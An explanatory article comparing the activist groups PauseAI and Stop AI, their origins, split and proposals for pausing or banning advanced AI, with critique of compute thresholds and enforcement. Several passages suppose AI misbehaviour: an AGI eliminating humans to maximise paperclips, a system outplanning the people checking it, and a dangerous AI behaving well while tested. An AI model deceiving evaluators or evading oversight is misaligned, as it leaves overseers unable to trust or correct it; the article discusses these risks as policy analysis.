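# PauseAI and Stop AI: a temporary pause or a permanent ban on advanced AI

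## Where PauseAI and Stop AI came from

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want governments to halt work on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because their members fear these systems could cause human extinction. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for an international pause that could end once developers have shown the technology to be safe. Stop AI, whose founders came from PauseAI, began in San Francisco in 2024 and campaigns for a permanent ban. PauseAI allows only legal protest, while members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and police have arrested them for it.

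### What the two groups fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds a human across most kinds of thinking, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Morgan (2026), who profiled Stop AI for the magazine UnHerd, uses the term for AI as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. In its written proposal to governments, Stop AI defines AGI more strictly, as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain. The definition affects which systems a ban on AGI would cover, since a system could meet Morgan's definition well before it met Stop AI's.

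Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds all humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many who fear it expect it to follow soon after AGI. An AI that could do AI research as well as its makers could design a better successor, which could design a better one again, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Stop AI's writers put the point of no return at the moment when an AI becomes better than the best human expert at inventing new AI. Members of the group disagreed about how soon that might happen. Its October 2024 press release cited experts who thought AGI could arrive that year. Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, replied in a commentary on the release, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Ellen, 2024), that the idea made no sense to him, because AI systems would first have to learn their way around a world far larger and messier than a game board.

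The control problem, or alignment problem, is how to make an AI that is more capable than its makers do what they intend, and keep doing it. Engineers train a modern AI model on huge amounts of data and then test it, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they can miss a goal that differs slightly from the one they intended. They can retrain a weak system if they find the fault later, but they may not get the chance with a system that can outplan the people checking it.

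The argument that AI could cause human extinction follows from that. Morgan retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AGI is instructed only to maximise the number of paperclips in existence, and does so even if that means eliminating human beings. The AGI only has to be very capable and have a goal that takes no account of people; it need not be conscious or hate anyone. Other researchers worry more about people using powerful AI to start wars or spread disease.

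These worries reached a wide public in 2023. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Barten and Meindertsma quote it. The statement gave no probability of extinction. Stop AI's press release gave a range of 14 to 30%, which it attributed to polls of experts, but Ellen pointed out that the two figures came from different surveys and that the survey behind the 30% was small and had a problem with self-selection. Experts disagree about the risk, and The Atlantic noted in an article on Stop AI that some people regard extinction by superintelligence as barely more than a fantasy and others as practically inevitable.

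### The six-month letter and PauseAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk. PauseAI (2024) counted over 33,000 signatures by the following February, but the companies kept training their systems.

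Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, took up the demand in May 2023, when he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in political decisions, and had spent several years reading about AI safety, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast he appeared on. PauseAI's first public action, according to its *About Us* page, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

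Will Petillo, a volunteer who joined about six months later, describes those beginnings in Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*. He says the group was more or less a continuation of the letter, and that Meindertsma started it because he felt nobody was making a sustained effort to bring about a pause. When Petillo joined, it was still "just a Discord server" (an online chat room) with Meindertsma "doing some stuff".

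PauseAI kept the letter's demand for a halt but changed how the halt would end. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of fixed length. By February 2024 Holly Elmore, who led the group's American arm, was telling reporters that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe", according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems of the day.) Her pause has no set end date, but it would lift once a condition was met, whereas a permanent ban has no such condition. The pause might still last for centuries if nobody ever met the condition. PauseAI's website now adds a political condition to the technical one, calling for a halt "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control".

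The Future of Life Institute has since moved in the same direction. In October 2025 it organised a statement, signed by Hinton among others, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. This is a pause because the prohibition could be lifted, although Bloomberg called it a ban in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

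PauseAI is now a network of organisations. Maxime Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI Global, the international body, and Meindertsma chairs its board. PauseAI has national chapters in Germany, France, Canada, Nigeria, Kenya and several other countries. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, leads PauseAI UK.

It is less clear whether PauseAI US is part of PauseAI. Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. PauseAI's website lists her among the heads of national chapters, but in a 2026 funding appeal PauseAI described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Goldman also reports that they are separate organisations. Elmore's statements therefore do not commit the international body, and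 the break with Stop AI's founders was largely a break with her.

### From "No AGI" to Stop AI

Before Stop AI existed, Sam Kirchner, an electrical technician who had moved from Seattle to San Francisco, organised protests under the name "No AGI", which was also a social media hashtag. On 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, which a few dozen people attended. They were protesting in part against OpenAI's decision the month before to remove a ban on military uses from its usage policy.

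The two organisers already wanted different things. Elmore asked for her pause "until it's safe". Kirchner told VentureBeat that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He suggested working instead on whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, to keep human thought ahead of any other kind. Besides extinction, he feared that people would lose the meaning they draw from their work if AGI did everything for them, which he called the psychological threat. Even a safe AGI would pose this threat, because it would still take over people's work. VentureBeat's reporter noted at the time that PauseAI, unlike No AGI, was open to AGI if someone could develop it safely.

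Kirchner then teamed up with Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics and a long record of protest. In 2022 Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. He came to San Francisco in 2024.

Both sides have given accounts of the split. PauseAI US issued a public statement in November 2025, after the office lockdown that WIRED reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. It said Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders did not allow Kirchner and Reichstadter "to do illegal direct actions", such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

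Stop AI's founders say they were the ones dissatisfied with PauseAI. Reichstadter told Morgan that he met Kirchner through PauseAI and that they bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI forbids. The Atlantic reported that Kirchner and others who had met on PauseAI's Discord server thought its approach too polite and turned to Gene Sharp's 1973 catalogue of nonviolent methods, which includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and advice on seeking imprisonment. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner argued that PauseAI might seem radical to people in the technology industry but is not radical to the general public, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether".

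The accounts agree that the split was over tactics and disagree only on which side ended the relationship. But the joint protest of February 2024 shows that their aims differed before anyone had blocked a door. If PauseAI had tolerated arrests, it might have kept the two men as volunteers without ever persuading them to support its demand for a temporary pause.

The sources cited here all name Kirchner and Reichstadter as founders of Stop AI, but they differ on whether there were others. Goldman and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* name only those two. The Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?* also introduces Ellen as a founder, though Morgan later calls Ellen an advisor. Stop AI (2025) listed only Kirchner and Reichstadter as co-founders in an April 2025 press release. By July the group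 had added Derek Allen, whom police had arrested at one of its blockades that February.

According to Morgan, Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes. The group expelled Kirchner that November after he allegedly assaulted another member. Stop AI has since said it removed both men.

The group they left is small and loosely organised. In her 2025 Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of both groups, describes it as a volunteer effort with no formal nonprofit behind it. She cites a press report of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. In October 2025 the members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as leader, and by April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of the leadership council, told Morgan that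 the group now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job loss as well as extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom".

Stop AI has also distanced itself from the researchers who share its fears. Elmore and Miller both came up through AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the safety field, although Elmore has grown critical of the movement. Stop AI has criticised both the field and the movement from outside. Transformer reports that in February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and accused a speaker, the chair of a trust that helps govern Anthropic, of being a murderer. On social media the group has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone.

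### The label "anti-AI"

Readers from PauseAI objected in the comments on Transformer's guide that its title labelled them anti-AI. One wrote that the group is "anti-AGI", that this is "COMPLETELY different", and that people who use the "anti-AI" label are usually lobbyists for big technology companies. Another pointed to PauseAI's FAQ, which describes most members as techno-optimists who found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk, and many as gadget lovers or people involved in AI development. On 28 November the editors added a note that not all of the groups oppose all forms of AI.

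That description of the members comes from PauseAI itself, but the group's public campaigning is consistent with it. Before a protest near Google DeepMind's offices, Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported the campaigners as saying that AI has "amazing potential" along with serious risks. But the headline of Goldman's April 2026 article still calls both organisations anti-AI groups.

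It fits Stop AI rather better. In its proposal, the group asks whether it wants to ban all AI and answers, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." But in the same proposal it demands that governments ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and gives a reason other than extinction.

PauseAI wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems, though the halt could later be lifted. Stop AI wants to permanently rid the world of general-purpose models, including those that already exist. PauseAI keeps its protests legal, while Stop AI openly breaks the law and accepts arrest. PauseAI also thinks someone may solve the control problem, which Stop AI considers impossible.

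## PauseAI's proposal: a global pause until safety is shown

PauseAI makes its demand in a short proposal on its website, which it has rewritten several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) asked for "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". Both versions set safety and democratic control as the conditions for ending the pause.

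The new opening line dropped GPT-4, which newer models had overtaken, and added the word "temporary". But PauseAI kept most of the clauses below that line, so its proposed law changed less than the opening did. The group revised the page again in April 2026, and its leaders now describe their public demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" under a binding international treaty.

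### The treaty and the agency

PauseAI wants individual governments to pause immediately, above all the United States, or even just California, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based. But its main demand is a treaty, because it does not expect any country or company to give up its lead for long while rivals keep training.

In 2024 PauseAI hoped the international AI safety summits would produce the treaty. Britain had hosted one in autumn 2023 and two more were planned, where leaders could agree on a text for every member of the United Nations to sign. By February 2025 three summits had taken place without producing anything legally binding. PauseAI then asked for a new, faster way of making treaties that would involve both the US and China, win support from every country and let no single country veto the result. It did not explain how to combine all of these. A treaty ordinarily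 binds only the states that join it, so removing a country's veto does not oblige it to stop training.

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI writes that economic sanctions may be enough to deal with countries that refuse to pause, but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". It does not expect China to be one of those cases. According to its *FAQ*, China regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country and was the only one to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety. Both points date from 2023 and show at most that China's government might be willing to talk.

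The treaty would set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. PauseAI's agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size and the release of each finished model. Before approving a release, it would require testing that includes red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do dangerous things. The agency would also hold regular meetings on progress in AI safety research. Its approval powers would go beyond those of the IAEA, which inspects reactors but leaves national regulators to license them.

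PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example of the size above which a developer would need approval. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them in 2020, and a phone can run a model with 1 billion, so the agency would receive applications from small companies and university groups as well as large companies. Most applicants could expect approval, because the halt itself would apply only to much larger models.

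### Which models the pause would stop

Above a certain line, PauseAI would allow developers to train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety. A model crosses the line if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Parameters:** it has more than 10^12 (a trillion).
- **Compute:** training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers use the total as a measure of how big a training run is.
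- **Capability:** in the 2024 version, its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. In the 2025 version, they expect it to score more than 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law.

GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU when OpenAI released it, so the 2025 capability test mostly restates the 2024 one as a number.

PauseAI added the capability test to catch smaller models. A model with half a trillion parameters, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, would fall under both the parameter and compute limits, but better training data or a better algorithm could still make it stronger than GPT-4. The capability test covers such a model, but it is the hardest of the three tests to apply because the company has to forecast the model's score before training it. PauseAI concedes that "enforcing a cap on capabilities is tricky" for this reason. MMLU is also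 an odd choice of test, because a multiple-choice exam measures knowledge more than the abilities PauseAI says it wants to restrict, which are manipulating people, planning strategically and writing code.

The proposal exempts narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI chose not to define "narrow" and relies on the three tests instead, because it says nearly all narrow models are small enough to stay below their thresholds. It also worries that a powerful enough narrow model could become dangerous. A very good image generator might learn something about coding in order to produce pictures of working computer code, and a very good video model might learn something about planning in order to produce a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover. The exemption therefore depends on size, and a large enough medical model would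 lose it.

### What a pause "beyond GPT-4" can mean now

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for a six-month pause. GPT-4 was the best model on the market at the time, so the pause would have stopped companies from training anything better.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice PauseAI's compute limit, so a company that wanted to train GPT-4 again from scratch would need to guarantee the model's safety first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 and 50 times PauseAI's limit.

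PauseAI does not ask companies to withdraw the models above the line that many people now use every day. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had also explained that the institute's pause did not extend to systems already on the market. PauseAI's own FAQ says that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal" and that the group does not consider current models an existential threat. PauseAI thinks most of the next models probably won't be either, but that companies will eventually build one that is if they keep going. Stop AI's proposal uses the same 10^25 figure but would also destroy models that already exist.

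Under PauseAI's text, people could keep using Grok 4, but xAI could not train another model a tenth of its size. That is a strange position for the industry, but it is consistent if the aim is to stop progress towards superintelligence and current models are not the danger. The rule is harder to apply when a company wants to update a model it already sells. Today's leading chatbots score above the limit of 86% on MMLU, so even a little further training, perhaps to fix a fault, would produce a model over the limit. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the proposal addresses updates.

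Governments could avoid some of this by raising the limit to the size of the largest model now in use. That would fit both the 2025 headline about "the most powerful general AI systems" and the FAQ, where PauseAI asks for a ban on "more powerful" systems. But PauseAI kept the limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP when it removed GPT-4 from the headline. A limit of 5×10^26 FLOP would let many companies catch up with xAI before they had to stop, and PauseAI would have to decide whether it could accept that.

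Some people who want a treaty would use a compute limit differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals that includes PauseAI's, recommends a threshold above which developers come under oversight. This recommendation is closer to the agency's approval process than to PauseAI's halt.

### How inspectors would check

PauseAI lists nine ways to find a forbidden training run. Inspectors would visit semiconductor factories, track graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), monitor where each chip is and have the chips report on their use. They would also inspect data centres and AI developers and watch for unusual energy use. Financial investigators would look for the funding, and governments would offer incentives to whistleblowers.

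Chips are worth tracking because so few places can make them. PauseAI argues that the US, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply to keep GPUs away from states that refuse to cooperate. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. A frontier training run also needs a lot of electricity and a purpose-built building, which are hard to hide. PauseAI thinks that criminals or private groups could not secretly gather enough resources to build AGI until at least a decade after the big companies could, but it does not show how it arrived at that figure. The argument is weaker for a government that can make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

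Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) set out a similar scheme in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose FLOP limits that a coalition led by the US and China would verify by tracking chips and monitoring their use. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but expect that advances in AI, or new ways of developing it, could make the scheme less effective. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

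All these methods are best suited to the compute test. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate the FLOP, but cannot tell from the chips what the model will score on an exam, or whether somebody has found a method that gets twice as much out of the same hardware. PauseAI acknowledges that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on compute, because hardware is easier to trace than software.

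### Limits on publishing and on hardware

PauseAI expects its own thresholds to work less well over time. It notes that training a model the size of GPT-3 costs millions of dollars, and that the cost is falling exponentially as chips and algorithms improve. It argues that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer, and that no agency can inspect every home computer.

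PauseAI therefore asks governments to consider limiting what researchers may publish. Its example is the Transformer, a 2017 design that nearly all current language models use. A discovery like that can suddenly make training much more efficient, and anyone who reads the paper can use it. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI suggested that governments could ban such publications by the means they already use against illegal pornography. In the April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) compared the limits to those in biosecurity, where it says restrictions on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. The biosecurity comparison is better because the danger of a paper on training models more cheaply lies in what readers might do with it, as with a paper on how to make a virus spread.

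PauseAI also asks governments to consider limits on hardware, including chip design, lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and newer technologies such as photonic chips and quantum computers. These limits are not part of its proposed treaty. They would affect people outside AI companies, such as physicists and makers of games consoles, and are much broader than the ban the group says it wants, which would cover only "very specific kinds of models".

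PauseAI also proposes two smaller measures to slow companies down in the meantime. It would ban developers from training on copyrighted material and hold them liable for crimes people commit using their systems. A government could pass either measure without a treaty.

### When the pause would end

The pause has two lifting conditions, safety and democratic control, and governments would have to meet both.

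PauseAI describes the safety condition differently in different places. The proposal requires developers to be able to guarantee a model's safety. In the FAQ, the halt lasts until we know how to build "provably safe AI", and on the page about risks, it lasts until there is "a broad consensus" that we know how to develop frontier AI safely. A consensus is much easier to reach than a proof. For example, engineers agree that airliners are safe to fly, but they cannot prove that a particular flight will land safely. Regulators set an acceptable level of risk for nuclear reactors, but PauseAI does not give one for AI. Neither full version names a body that would declare the condition met.

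Democratic control is a separate condition because a safe superintelligence would still give enormous power to whoever directed it. PauseAI writes that it would be too powerful for a single company or country to control. To apply this condition, the group added a rule in April 2026 that a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it was safe. The coalition could object to the instructions the AI's operators gave it or the values they had instilled in it. The rule relies on coalitions because PauseAI had spent the previous year asking for a treaty process that no single country could veto. If the US built a superintelligence that followed American values, for example, a large group of other countries would have good reason to block it, as they would if China built one that followed Chinese values.

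The pause could therefore outlast a solution to the control problem, or last forever if there is no solution. PauseAI acknowledges that alignment may be unsolvable and writes, "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems." That sentence is in both the 2024 and 2025 versions, a few lines below a headline that calls the pause temporary. PauseAI's leaders similarly wrote in 2026 that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control.

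In that case the pause would last as long as a permanent ban, except that someone could reopen the question by showing that they had solved the control problem. To allow for this, PauseAI's agency would keep reviewing safety research. It could also approve some larger training runs if developers could assure their safety, because PauseAI accepts that researchers may need bigger models to learn how to align them. If alignment research failed, PauseAI writes, people could still try to increase human intelligence by other means.

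### The objection that the pause would never end

Even Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip example, has worried that the public might one day become too afraid of AI. On its page about risks, PauseAI summarises his concern that if all AI development became taboo or illegal, people would lose the technology's benefits, including any help it could give against other threats to human survival.

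History gives some support to the worry that a temporary pause could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear plants, then decided to close all its plants. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, and governments show no sign of lifting them. But biologists who agreed to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety rules soon afterwards, and the US government lifted its 2014 pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous after about three years. People who fear for their jobs could also support an AI pause, and they would have little reason to want it lifted even if safety researchers were satisfied.

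PauseAI replies that governments can keep a pause from becoming permanent by stating in advance the conditions under which development should resume, and by banning only the largest general models. That might help prevent a taboo, but it does much less about the lack of any known way to prove that a powerful AI is safe. A dangerous AI might behave well while people were testing it, so passing tests wouldn't prove it safe, and PauseAI itself warns that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough". If no one knows how to meet the conditions for resuming, the pause might never end. PauseAI would presumably answer that if no one can show a system is safe, no one should build it. The two sides would then be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by going without it.

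A pause also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. As training becomes cheaper, governments have to watch more people, and any country that breaks the agreement could become extremely rich. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. Opponents of a long pause conclude that it would eventually need something like a worldwide police state, with surveillance of ordinary computers and censorship of ordinary research. PauseAI's suggested limits on publishing show that it has seen the same problem, but it has not said how far it would go to solve it. The objection is weaker against a ten-year pause than a hundred-year one, and PauseAI cannot promise how long its pause would last.

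### The objection that the pause would end in a sudden jump

If companies stopped training bigger models but chips kept improving, companies could use all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. PauseAI quotes a version of the argument by Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause. The amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled roughly every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

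At this rate, a budget that buys 10^25 FLOP today, PauseAI's limit, would buy 1.6×10^26 after ten years and about 2.6×10^27 after twenty, roughly five times the estimate for Grok 4. A company that could afford to train Grok 4 at the start could train a model with 16 times the compute a decade later for the same money. It would skip the sizes in between, where researchers might have noticed problems while the models were still too weak to do much harm. These figures count only better chips, but *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, extends the point to better algorithms and improvements made after training. If a ban covered only large training runs, ending it might lead to far faster progress than there would have been without it, and to a fiercer race between countries. The same could happen if people decided that the advocates of a pause had "cried wolf".

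PauseAI calls a hardware overhang "a serious concern", though it also thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It first replies that the relevant hardware improvements should be paused too, which is one reason its proposal limits chip design. It also replies that nobody should lift the pause until they know how to build safe AI, including AI trained on the better hardware. The second reply is more convincing, because Belrose's jump happens when governments lift the pause all at once. Under PauseAI's scheme, the agency would still have to approve each training run, so it could let companies move up one step at a time. But that only works if the agency is still in control when the pause ends. If a major country left the treaty after ten years, it could use everything the chip industry had produced in the meantime, and the other countries would have to choose between racing it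 and forcing it to stop.

PauseAI's organisers have not claimed to have settled this. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post about acting under uncertainty, lists open questions, including how dangerous an overhang would be, whether it could cause a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities, and whether hardware progress can be paused at all. If hardware progress cannot be paused, PauseAI loses its first reply and has to depend entirely on the treaty holding.

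The group also admits that politicians are unlikely to adopt its proposal exactly as written, and that a compromise, such as a national pause that lets a less careful country reach AGI first, might be worse than no pause. This is hard to reconcile with its call for the US or California to pause now. PauseAI responds that waiting is riskier. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible one. Negotiating a treaty could take years, so by that reasoning governments should start before they know how much time they have. But Russell's rule doesn't settle whether a country should pause alone in the meantime, because a shorter deadline also leaves less time for other countries to join before one of them reaches AGI.

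## Stop AI's proposal: a permanent ban and the destruction of existing models

Unlike PauseAI's proposed pause, Stop AI's proposed ban has no condition for lifting it. Stop AI asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI" because the group thinks nobody could ever have experimental proof that such a system would stay safe forever. The group also believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", which would be a reason to keep the ban even if someone solved the control problem.

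The group wrote its proposal in August 2024 and last edited it in February 2025. The proposal contains seven demands of governments. Some are meant to stop companies from building AGI, and others deal with harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and biased insurance decisions.

### Destroying the models that exist

Stop AI wants governments to make companies end all work on general-purpose models, destroy the ones they have and never build another. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. The group chose GPT-4 as the threshold because it can learn tasks that nobody programmed it to do, and the group fears this ability could lead to recursive self-improvement.

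That definition covers nearly every chatbot people use today. PauseAI would let people keep these chatbots, but Stop AI would take them away. Under its proposal, governments would disband any company devoted solely to general-purpose AI, presumably including OpenAI and Anthropic, while a company like Google would lose only the division that builds such models.

The case for destroying existing models depends on how dangerous they already are. Stop AI says AI could start improving itself "any moment now". It cites claims that AI already matches the median human expert on AI research tasks and that OpenAI's o3 model is the 175th best programmer in the world. Both claims come from social media posts, and the o3 ranking is based on programming contests, where the problems are short and have known answers.

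A better argument for destroying existing models is that, if they speed up AI research, researchers could use them during a halt to find better training methods. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would leave current AI in use, note that some large technology companies claim AI writes a substantial part of their code. They would deal with this by restricting the research. Stop AI would destroy the models, which is more thorough but would also take them from everyone who uses them for something else.

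A company could easily delete a model that exists only on its own servers. But anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and people all over the world have copies. Stop AI wants to ban the open release of large models, but that would not remove the copies people already have. To destroy those, governments would have to search private computers.

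### The compute cap

Stop AI's compute cap starts at the same 10^25 FLOP as PauseAI's, but governments would destroy any neural network that a developer had trained with more than that. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Nearly all modern AI works this way.)

The cap would miss some of the models that Stop AI wants to destroy. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so both fall under the cap despite being more capable than GPT-4. Stop AI expected this problem, and says that as algorithms improve, governments will have to lower the cap or use another measure, such as the number of parameters.

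They propose to get ahead of the problem by capping all neural networks at 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion (10^13) times lower. They describe this as 1 teraFLOP and say it is "similar in power" to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with 80 teraFLOPS.

The comparison is mistaken because the cap limits the total number of operations in a training run, while Watson's 80 teraFLOPS is the number it could perform each second. At that speed, Watson would reach the cap of 10^12 operations in 0.0125 seconds. A recent smartphone would need about one second. A cap that allowed whatever Watson could do in a day would be about 7×10^18 FLOP, seven million times higher.

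### What a developer could train under 10^12 FLOP

LeNet-5 shows how low the cap is. Yann LeCun and his colleagues published this small neural network in 1998 to recognise handwritten digits, and banks used systems of this kind to read cheques. It has about 340,000 connections. To process one image, the network does a multiplication and an addition for each connection, so two operations. Working out how to correct each connection afterwards takes roughly twice as many again, which makes six operations per connection for each training image. LeCun's team used 60,000 images and went through the whole set 20 times:

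340,000 × 6 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.4×10^12 FLOP

That is more than twice the cap, and the team would have had to stop training during the ninth pass. Stop AI's rule would therefore forbid a 1998 program that can only tell digits apart.

The writers claim that the cap "will allow some innovation of domain-specific AI tools", meaning tools for a single field. Training most of the narrow tools that people value would far exceed the cap. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015 that researchers have adapted for many kinds of medical scan, needs about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one picture. By the same arithmetic as for LeNet-5, training it would reach the cap after about 40 pictures, and its developers used more than a million. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3×10^21 FLOP to train by outside estimates, or three billion times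 the cap.

These cases are not unusual. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) traced the training compute of 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. The trend for the deep learning era, which began around 2010, starts above 10^14 FLOP, so even then a typical milestone system used more than a hundred times the compute Stop AI would allow.

Developers could still train very small networks, such as one that predicts a machine's next breakdown from a few sensor readings. They could also use software without neural networks, which the cap does not cover. So "some innovation" is literally true, but a hospital could not get a program to find tumours. A cap based on a day of Watson's time would have allowed ResNet-50 but not AlphaFold.

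One argument for a very low cap is that it would protect against better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 10^13 in about 29 years, and a permanent ban has to plan that far ahead. But governments could lower the cap gradually as methods improved, without forbidding cheque readers now. The writers do not expect even a cap of 10^12 to be permanent, since they say it would keep a safe distance from general-purpose AI "at least for a little while".

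Stop AI recognizes how disruptive the cap would be and wants existing systems above it phased out slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse". But it adds that it would prefer a quick phase-out to a slow one, because a collapse would be better than human extinction. That preference makes sense only if those systems raise the risk of extinction. A bank's fraud detector and a phone's speech recognition run on neural networks far above the cap, but the proposal doesn't argue that either could lead to superintelligence.

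### Tracking the hardware

Stop AI wants governments to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons and to cut off any company that tries to build general-purpose AI. Tracking hardware would work for the 10^25 cap, because a training run of that size takes thousands of specialised chips, but not for the 10^12 cap, because ordinary phones and laptops can do that much computation.

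Scher and colleagues also propose strict limits. They would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which is stricter than Stop AI's first cap. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and monitoring. Below 10^22, which is ten billion times Stop AI's final cap of 10^12, it would need neither. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors could leave ordinary computer owners alone. To enforce Stop AI's final cap, inspectors would have to check what people were doing on their home computers.

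### An agency that believes control is impossible

Stop AI also wants a new US federal agency devoted solely to protecting Americans from AI. Its members could not benefit from AI's development, and they would have to understand the technology well enough not to need the companies to explain it. Governments now rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, a weakness that both rules address.

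The third rule, which the group considers the most important, is that members must believe the control problem is impossible to solve. It argues that members who didn't believe this would fail to do what a permanent ban requires. Companies would have billions of dollars at stake in persuading the regulator that their newest safety method worked, and officials who thought a solution was possible might accept a bad one. PauseAI's agency would be vulnerable to that pressure because its job would include deciding which training runs are safe enough.

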